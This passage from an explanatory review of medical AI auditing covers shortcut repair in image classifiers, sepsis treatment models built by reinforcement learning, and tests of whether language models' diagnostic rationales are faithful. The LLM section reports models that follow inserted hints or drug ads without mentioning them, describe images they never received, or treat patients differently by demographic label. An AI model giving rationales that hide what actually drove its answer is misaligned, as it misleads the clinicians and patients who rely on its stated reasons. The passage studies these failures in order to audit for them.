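Pahde and colleagues call their repair cycle Reveal2Revise. For the black circles on the skin images, it works as follows:

1. Find the problem. Clustering reveals a group of melanoma images with black circles.
2. Model it. The team fits a concept direction to these images and ranks all the others along it. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects their labels, and the team fits the direction again.
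3. Correct the network, using one of the methods below.
4. Test it again on clean images and on images of every diagnosis with a circle added.

One method of correction is to continue training with a penalty on sensitivity to the pixels where the artefact lies. This requires someone, or a concept heatmap, to mark the area. A second method penalises sensitivity along the concept direction instead:

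L = L_class + λ (∇f(a(x)) · v)²

L_class is the ordinary classification error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third method, projection, needs no training. It subtracts part of the activity along v, so the later layers process every image as if it had no circle. A variant does this only for images that seem to contain a circle.

The table gives the accuracy of three types of network on clean images, followed by their accuracy on images with the circle.

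| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85, 0.25 | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.81, 0.27 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 0.82, 0.73 | 0.84, 0.51 | 0.77, 0.59 |
| Penalty on concept direction | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.76 | 0.81, 0.31 |
| Projection, all images | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.82, 0.59 | 0.81, 0.30 |
| Projection, only images with the circle | 0.84, 0.59 | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.81, 0.30 |

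Most of the corrections reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. The exception was projection on VGG16, which halved accuracy, probably because the concept direction overlapped with valid evidence. Limiting the projection to images with the circle avoided this loss. Even after correction, every network did worse when the circle was present, except VGG16 with projection on all images. No method was best for all three networks.

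The repair worked better for another planted artefact, extra brightness on chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. The penalty on the concept direction raised VGG16's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.53 to 0.82, while its accuracy on normal X-rays stayed at 0.83.

Low sensitivity does not prove that a repair worked. In the vision transformer, the penalty reduced sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The network may have been detecting the circle through another pattern of activity. When Fel and colleagues penalised one fixed direction for the background in bird photographs, the network began encoding the background in another. Recalculating the direction every 100 training steps largely solved the problem.

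The heart tracings showed the opposite mismatch. After projection, false alarms for thickened heart muscle on tracings with added static fell from 43% to 2%, although, judging by the TCAV score, the model relied slightly more on the static. The team therefore had to test on the altered images and tracings to find out whether its repairs had worked.

Fel and colleagues tried similar penalties on a real shortcut, the chest drain. They trained a classifier on 1,152 films, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The classifier was right for 33.3% of patients in its worst combination. Training on balanced films raised this to 56.0%. Penalising several directions based on the language model's suggested shortcuts did as well as balanced training,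 and in some cases better.

This is a promising result for a shortcut that no human had to name, but 56% is still poor, and with 25 patients per group, one patient changes the figure by four percentage points. The method also relied on drain labels, which the team used to choose a balanced set of 600 films for calculating the directions and to select the best settings.

### Present in the network, but is it used?

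Developers can also try to keep a wrong concept, or confounder, separate from the disease during training. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares methods that split a network's final features into one part for the disease and another for the confounder. Training penalises any statistical dependence between the two parts, which the methods measure in different ways, such as distance correlation or mutual information. Adversarial training instead keeps the features together and adjusts them to make it hard for a second classifier to predict the confounder.

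For one test, Müller and Berens selected chest X-rays so that a patient's sex matched the label for fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training images. They tested the networks on the original test X-rays and on a set in which the link was reversed. They also measured how often a simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the features meant for the disease; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

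| Training method | AUROC, original films | AUROC, link reversed | Sex identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis during training. Sex was about as easy to identify after rebalancing as after adversarial training, but the rebalanced network performed far better when the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed. In a similar test with retinal scans and a planted noise pattern, rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.90 when the link was reversed, although the simple classifier still detected the noise in 80% of cases, compared with 84% before.

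A network can therefore contain information about a concept without relying on it much, if its later layers give that information little weight. In the invented example, the score did not depend on the number that indicated the drain.

On the chest X-rays, separating the features gave no clear benefit beyond rebalancing, because the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is smaller than the variation between training runs. It helped more on the retinal scans, where adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98.

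### Repair with very few counterexamples

Rebalancing depends on enough patients who break the pattern. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when there are hardly any. For most of their datasets, they used only 800 training images, with 8 images for each of the rarest combinations.

Two datasets contained slides of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. In version A, the hospital matched the diagnosis for 98% of slides. In version B, nearly all the cancer slides came from one hospital, but the healthy slides came equally from both. A third dataset showed ovarian follicles, which the network had to classify as growing or not. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and confounder. Methods that needed confounder labels were given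 correct ones.

| Correction | Slides, version A | Slides, version B | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
| Refit last layer on balanced images | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Give more weight to the worst group | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Projection | 72.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| Penalty on concept direction | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Retrain on counterfactual images | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

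Delzer and Bender conclude that the methods based on explanations, the last three in the table, generally work better than the others. Retraining on counterfactual images did best on six of the nine datasets, which also include photographs of faces and artificial images. Bender helped to invent that method, and it had an advantage in the comparison because a network trained on unbiased data labelled the counterfactual images, in place of a human expert. On version B of the slides, retraining this way reduced accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

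Results were usually worse when the confounder labels came from clustered heatmaps. With these labels, the penalty on the concept direction gave an average accuracy of 68.8% on the follicle data, lower than with no correction. Choosing settings was also unreliable, because the validation data for most datasets contained only two images of each rare combination. More counterexamples would probably help with both training and testing. On the follicle data, which had at least 93 training images of each combination, refitting the last layer came within about one percentage point of the best method.

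## Treatment-recommendation models

Most of the models covered so far estimate whether a patient has a disease or how the patient will fare. A treatment model has to estimate how much better the patient would do with a treatment than without it. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has one dose of a scarce drug and two patients who might get it.

| | Risk of death untreated | Risk of death treated | Benefit |
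|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Suppose patient A has a higher risk of death than patient B, but treating 100 patients like A with a drug would prevent 2 deaths, while treating 100 like B would prevent 10. A model that ranks patients by risk would recommend the drug for A first, while one that ranks them by benefit would recommend it for B first.

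A treatment model should base its recommendations on features that change how much a patient benefits from treatment. A feature that only predicts a bad outcome is the wrong criterion, even if it would be a good one for prognosis. But the same feature can sometimes predict both. If a drug cut everyone's risk by a quarter, a patient at 40% risk would gain 10 percentage points and a patient at 20% only 5, so ranking patients by risk would be correct. An auditor who sees that a treatment model relies on severity of illness therefore can't tell from that alone whether something is wrong.

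Developers can't use a treatment's benefit to a patient as a label, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

A well-known attempt to get around this problem is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for adults with sepsis in intensive care. The team built it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the series of actions that earns the most reward:

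1. The team took the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays at a US teaching hospital and divided each into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 patient states, based on 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. It defined 25 possible actions by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
3. It set a reward of 100 points for surviving 90 days and a penalty of 100 for dying.
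4. It used the records to estimate how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action.
5. An algorithm then found the action with the highest expected reward in each state. The resulting list of actions is called a policy.

Leaving out any discount for later rewards, the value of action a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state if the patient gets the best available action from then on. If a dose leads to a state worth 80 in 70% of cases and one worth −20 in the rest, the dose is worth 50 points.

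On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under its policy.

### Scoring doses that nobody gave

The team could not try the policy on patients, so it estimated the results from past records using weighted importance sampling. This method relies on patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses, and counts each of them more heavily if such treatment was rare:

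w = Π π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

The weight w is the product of one ratio for each step t. Each ratio is the probability that the AI policy would choose the dose the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would. If the policy allows only one dose per state, and doctors chose that dose half the time at each of three steps, a patient who received all three recommended doses gets a weight of 8. A patient who received a different dose at any step gets a weight of zero.

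By this method, the AI policy scored 84.5 at the other hospitals and the doctors' policy 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how far such scores can be trusted. Three of them had helped develop the AI Clinician. They trained similar policies on sepsis patients from the same database and set aside 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of these had a weight above zero, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13. One version of the method gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anyone, because the only patients whose care matched it were well enough to need neither drug.

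The AI Clinician's developers had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for random doses and for no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the doses survivors received.

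They also found that some policies recommended minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option doctors had hardly ever tried. The recommendations were also unstable because they depended partly on the clustering algorithm's random start, which has no medical basis. When the team repeated the clustering with 100 states and a different random start, the new policy's recommendations matched the first's only 26% of the time.

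### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that giving no drugs had scored better than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions of the sepsis model its developers built. They made their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

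Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this was a different model, trained on a small fraction of the original data, and that one patient proves little. Both objections are fair. Komorowski and colleagues explained the high score for giving no drugs as Gottesman and colleagues had, and pointed out that their own policy used more vasopressor than doctors did. But their explanation also confirms that the scoring method can make a dangerous policy look good.

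Komorowski and colleagues added that they had limited the model to doses doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, they had done so 5% of the time or less, so there was little evidence about its effects. They accepted that little can be inferred when the AI and the doctors disagree. Those are the cases in which the AI's advice would change a patient's treatment. They described the system as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for clinical use.

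The two groups also disagreed about whether the AI Clinician was interpretable. Its developers had trained random forests to predict when doctors would give each drug and when the model would, then ranked the inputs by importance. They concluded that the model's decisions relied mainly on sensible clinical measurements. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that copies doctors but withdraws treatment from patients with many chronic illnesses. An importance ranking would list measures of chronic illness, which look like reasonable inputs, without showing that the policy used them to withhold care. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the ranking was meant to identify such inputs, but agreed that it could not explain the dose for an individual patient.

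### Testing for dangerous doses

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later tested its behaviour directly. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four dangerous decisions. The table shows how often doctors made each decision when the patient's condition made it possible.

| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Doctors' rate |
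|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made 6% fewer dangerous decisions than doctors. Retraining it with a 30-point penalty for each one increased the reduction to 12%. This is a modest improvement, since the retrained model still recommended dangerous decisions in 18,929 of 984,269 steps.

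Some of those decisions may have been reasonable. The team used Shapley values to find out which patients had received "dangerous" treatment from doctors. Those left with low blood pressure tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately.

The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, while the doctors' policy scored 0. If survival still earned 100 points and death −100, a score of 99.5 would mean almost nobody died, which is hard to believe.

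### Doctors shown doses and explanations

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations affect what doctors do with such advice. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI dose, or an AI dose with a list of the most important inputs. The AI dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml with it. The shift for vasopressors was the same with or without the explanation.

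Several doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible. An auditor would want to follow up these comments, whether or not they changed any prescriptions. But the experiment did not compare safe doses with unsafe ones, so it can't show whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that did include unsafe doses. The researchers put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The researchers had invented all the doses and made the unsafe ones extreme. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe doses, they either said they would stop the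 dose or asked for a senior opinion.

Each recommended dose came with four explanations, including the predicted change in mortality and the most influential training cases. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. It settled on each explanation an average of 94 times when the dose was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Doctors' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

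The doctors may have recognised the extreme doses as wrong on their own. They always saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of antidepressant choices in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice even when the model gives no explanation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model, which estimates mortality under 12 treatment plans by comparing a patient with similar past patients. The model scored better than doctors overall in 6,928 patients, but not in some types of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 doctors up to six complex cases each. Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment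 made choices that an expert panel rated as optimal 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a dose close to it rather than the exact dose. Doctors without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from 56.3%.

### The criteria of a vasopressin model

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision, made each hour, about whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained the model on 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 at 227 other US hospitals. The model would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors did so in 31%. It also tended to start the drug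 earlier and when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When treatment matched the model's advice, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

The team used Shapley values to find the model's main criteria. *OVISS*, an appraisal on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, lists these as the time since shock began, an organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose, and lactate, a blood marker of severe illness. All four are medically relevant, but the last three also indicate how likely a patient is to die. The Shapley values show that these inputs influence the recommendation, but not whether they affect how much a patient benefits from vasopressin.

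The reward also matters. The model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each hour of survival, plus points for improved measurements. As The Bottom Line points out, leaving aside the points for measurements, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When the team gave the components other than death equal weight, the model no longer scored better than doctors. An auditor should therefore examine the reward as well as the inputs, just as an auditor of a diagnostic model should examine the label.

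### Why records cannot prove that a treatment would have worked

Doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the outcome. In a hypothetical example, a drug lowers the risk of death for everyone, but doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
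| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If the records include severity, a model can compare patients within each of the first two rows and learn that the drug helps. If doctors judged severity by eye and did not record it, the model has only the last row, and the drug appears harmful. Adding more patients with the same gap in their records would not correct this, and neither would importance sampling, because its weights depend only on recorded data. A perfectly faithful explanation would show that the model had learned that the drug is harmful, but not that this is false.

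Patient records have gaps. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid that patients lose through routes nobody measures. A model might recommend more fluid to replace it, while the doctor can see that the patient already has too much fluid.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the data in the vasopressin study did not include antibiotics or whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. The study's researchers had calculated that a missing factor could explain away their result if it were associated with a 46% increase in both the chance of receiving the treatment and the chance of the outcome. Such a factor would not be unusually strong in intensive care.

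Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign treatment by chance, so severely ill patients should be about equally common in both groups. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the risk of death was 5% lower with treatment, with a confidence interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. Those trials did not test this model's timing, so the model could still be right. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the model's timing or to usual care.

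## Language models that diagnose: stated reasons and actual reasons

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can read a patient's notes, name a diagnosis and write out its reasons, or rationale, in plain English. This rationale is easier to obtain and understand than Shapley values or heatmaps, but it may have little to do with what determined the diagnosis.

### Why a rationale is not a record of the computation

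A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It produces both the diagnosis and the rationale this way. No step in this process translates the numbers that made "pneumonia" more probable than "heart failure" into words. The model learned to write rationales from human text, so it tends to produce reasons that a doctor would find convincing.

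A rationale written after the diagnosis can't have influenced it. Developers and users can also have the model write intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. Those steps become input for later calculations, so they can affect the answer, but something in the patient's notes can also affect it without appearing in any step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes the general case against treating such steps as an explanation.

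### Inserting a cue

An auditor can test a rationale's faithfulness without seeing inside the model. The auditor adds a cue that should not affect the diagnosis, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue.

In an invented example, a patient has sudden, tearing chest pain and a different blood pressure in each arm, which suggest a tear in the wall of the aorta. An auditor runs the case through the model 100 times as written and 100 times with an added line stating that the answer is a heart attack.

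| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Torn aorta | 96 | 40 |
| Heart attack | 4 | 60 |
| Heart-attack answers whose rationale mentions the line | | 12 of 60 |

The line is a decision criterion, because it raised the number of wrong answers from 4 to 60. The rationales for 48 of those 60 answers don't mention it. They might cite the patient's chest pain and age, which are true and fit a heart attack. A doctor who acted on such a rationale might give a clot-dissolving drug, which can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

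*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the models got 86% to 92% right. When a hint named a wrong option, they chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still chose the wrong option 80% of the time.

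A hint that claims to give the correct answer is close to an instruction, so these rates don't show how often misleading notes would change a diagnosis. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared a bare hint of this kind with a false clinical claim supporting the same wrong option. The study tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 8,627 questions, and checked what the responses mentioned on 1,153 of them.

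| | DeepSeek-R1 (small) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a false claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare statement | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the false claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the bare statement | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The model had chosen the wrong option in 61% to 88% of the responses that did not mention the bare statement, so most of these omissions cannot be explained by the model having resisted the cue. The effect of the statement also depended on its supposed source. A bare statement attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 points when the prompt attributed it to the patient.

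All three models write a long reasoning trace before a shorter response. The two open models' traces omitted the cue in only 2% to 19% of cases, far less often than their responses did. A second language model, reading gpt-oss-120b's traces, flagged 78% of the answers that the cue had changed, at a threshold where it also flagged 5% of normal answers. The best rate from responses alone was 32%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full traces of their leading models, so a hospital using one can usually check only the response.

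Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a cue makes a rationale unfaithful, since the rationale may still describe other influences correctly. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 DeepSeek-R1 traces that led to the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They removed the cue from each question, gave the model the first part of the trace, and let it finish. The more of the trace they kept, the more likely the wrong answer became. The traces therefore affected the answer, even though they didn't mention the cue that had shaped them.

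GPT-5.4 was harder to mislead than the two open models, but its responses mentioned the cue about as rarely as gpt-oss-120b's did. It is the newest model tested, so the results may not hold for later models.

### Removing the stated reasons

Researchers also run the test in reverse, deleting a fact that the rationale cites and seeing whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with six models and 150 MedQA questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, and only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini based its answer on DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the jaw and palate did not. Bolla and colleagues therefore count the jaw and palate as reasons made up after the fact.

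That doesn't follow, because when several findings point to the same disease, a sound diagnosis can stay the same when any one of them is deleted. This may also explain why deletions changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Easy cases contain more evidence than a model needs, while an uncertain answer may change no matter which finding is deleted. A better test would also delete cited findings together, and delete uncited ones as a control.

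Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test in which about 10% of deletions changed the answer. The deletions lowered the three models' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. The researchers report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their comparison is between the share of wrong answers corrected and the share of right answers spoiled, and ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct.

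Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, provide stronger evidence by changing facts in questions and checking whether the rationale reflects the changes. In a question about preventing acute mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute illness and recommended the same drug. They also changed patients' age and sex, the severity of illness, and whether a finding was present. Across the 11 models whose rationales they could examine, 72.9% of the changes neither appeared in the rationale nor altered the answer.

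The unchanged answers were rarely mistakes, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a rationale about an acute illness is a poor explanation when the question describes a chronic one. In a separate test, the team corrupted the written reasoning steps and had the models continue from there, which changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in 12 of 14 models. However, the question was still in the prompt, so the models could have solved it again from scratch. Most of the models were also small by current standards.

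All of these studies used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a version for free-text answers is missing.

### Patient labels and wording

A patient's background is much easier to change in text than in an X-ray, where nobody knows which visual signal reveals race. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same medical details. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often recommended no further testing for low-income ones.

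*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models in the study also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences, although a patient's housing can be a fair reason to change a discharge plan.

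A language model may also give a different answer when someone asks the same question again. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that bias audits rarely compare their results with how often this happens. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers across six models. Bolla and colleagues found that rephrasing the question alone changed an average of about 22% of answers in what appear to be the same six models. The 20.3% is therefore weak evidence of bias. The results of Omar and colleagues are more convincing because random variation would not consistently favour richer patients.

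In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues did allow for the background rate. They altered the style of about 200 patient messages and asked four models, including GPT-4, whether each patient should manage the problem at home. The table shows the effects in percentage points, beyond the variation between repeated answers to the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
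|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The results for spaces and lower case are the clearest, because simple software made those edits and could not have altered the medical content. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, rewrote the messages in colourful or uncertain language and might have changed their medical content. It also classified the advice in every response, so the figures may include some of its errors. The four models tested are now old, but *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) also found that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words.

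A model's stated rationale is unlikely to reveal that a patient's income or typing errors influenced its answer, because either would look absurd as a reason for withholding a scan. An auditor therefore has to compare the model's answers to paired messages that differ only in such details.

### Answers about images that are not there

For language models that also accept images, an auditor can test whether the model needs the image by asking the same question without it. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily described images they had not been given, including signs of disease, and wrote detailed reasoning about them. The models also scored highly on medical image tests without seeing any images.

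Such scores are possible because the question often contains enough clues to guess the answer. If the text describes a lifelong smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, "a lung tumour" is a good guess at what the X-ray shows. The models' scores fell markedly when the prompt stated that there was no image and instructed them to guess. This suggests that the usual prompt, which implies that an image is present, leads them to rely more on clues in the text.

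If a model describes a shadow on an X-ray it was never given, its rationale cannot be a report of what it saw. But a correct answer without the image doesn't prove that the model ignores the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can tell from a single output whether the model used the image, and compares responses with and without the image as an indirect measure. An auditor could also substitute another patient's X-ray and see whether the answer changes. With an open model, Visual Concept Ranking can then help find the visual features that matter to the answer.

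### Words that give away the discharge date

Some clinical language models produce only a probability, so they give no reasons to check. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) audited one such model, BioClinicalBERT. They trained it on notes from 1,956 planned spine operations at one hospital to predict which patients would go home the next day (438 did).

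The team excluded notes written too close to discharge, then used SHAP to find the words that most influenced the predictions. These included "discharge", its abbreviation "dc", and phrases suggesting the patient would leave soon. The model was partly detecting the staff's own plans, much as the sepsis models detected doctors' suspicions.

The team then used these results to edit the training data, blanking out words that were both highly influential and on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "home" and "tomorrow". For example, it blanked out "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The team retrained the model on the edited notes and tested it on unedited ones. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

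| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model produced fewer false alarms and more accurate probabilities, but it missed more of the patients who went home. Cho and colleagues say it also gave less weight to discharge terms. However, they did not try blanking out random words, so the improvement may have come from blanking out words in general. The audit also relied on a prepared list, so it could remove only words the team already suspected.

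The selection of notes may have left another clue. For patients who went home the next day, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, its stated rule would also allow notes from later days. A note about the third day after surgery would show that the patient had not gone home the next day.

A phrase like "likely home tomorrow" is a reasonable criterion for planning beds, but the surgeon who wrote it learns nothing new from it. The notes may not be necessary, since a model that used only coded data, mainly procedures and demographics, had an AUROC of 0.95.

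### Checking a rationale against the notes

A rationale can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Xu and colleagues call a rationale "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, but accept that it might still help a reader check that answer. A doctor can check whether the patient's notes contain the findings it cites, whether guidelines support the conclusion, and whether anything in the notes contradicts it. In the invented chest-pain case, a rationale for diagnosing a heart attack might pass the first two checks, but it would fail the third because the notes record unequal blood pressures.

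A rationale that passes all three checks makes a good case for the model's answer for that patient, which may be all the doctor needs for a single decision. But the checks do not show what the model relied on, so they give little assurance about its answer for the next patient. They also require medical knowledge. When Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions, the physicians found clear differences between the models, while the lay people rated them about equally well.

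These checks can miss the influence of advertising on a model's drug recommendations. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, and that placing a clearly labelled advertisement in the prompt raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), the advertisements shifted choices between acceptable drugs, so the responses still followed guidelines. A doctor checking any single response would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

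Only 29.9% of responses mentioned the advertisement. It had an effect of more than 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models but no clear effect in the three most advanced Claude models. One of those, Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned the advertisement more often than any other model, in 56% of its responses.

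## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model

An audit can miss that a model relies on a wrong criterion, and a hospital may then count on its doctors to notice the fault when they use the model. A doctor who sees the model's reasons next to its diagnosis might recognize that the reasons are bad and disregard the diagnosis. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving clinicians explanations along with advice that was sometimes wrong.

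### Biased models with revealing heatmaps

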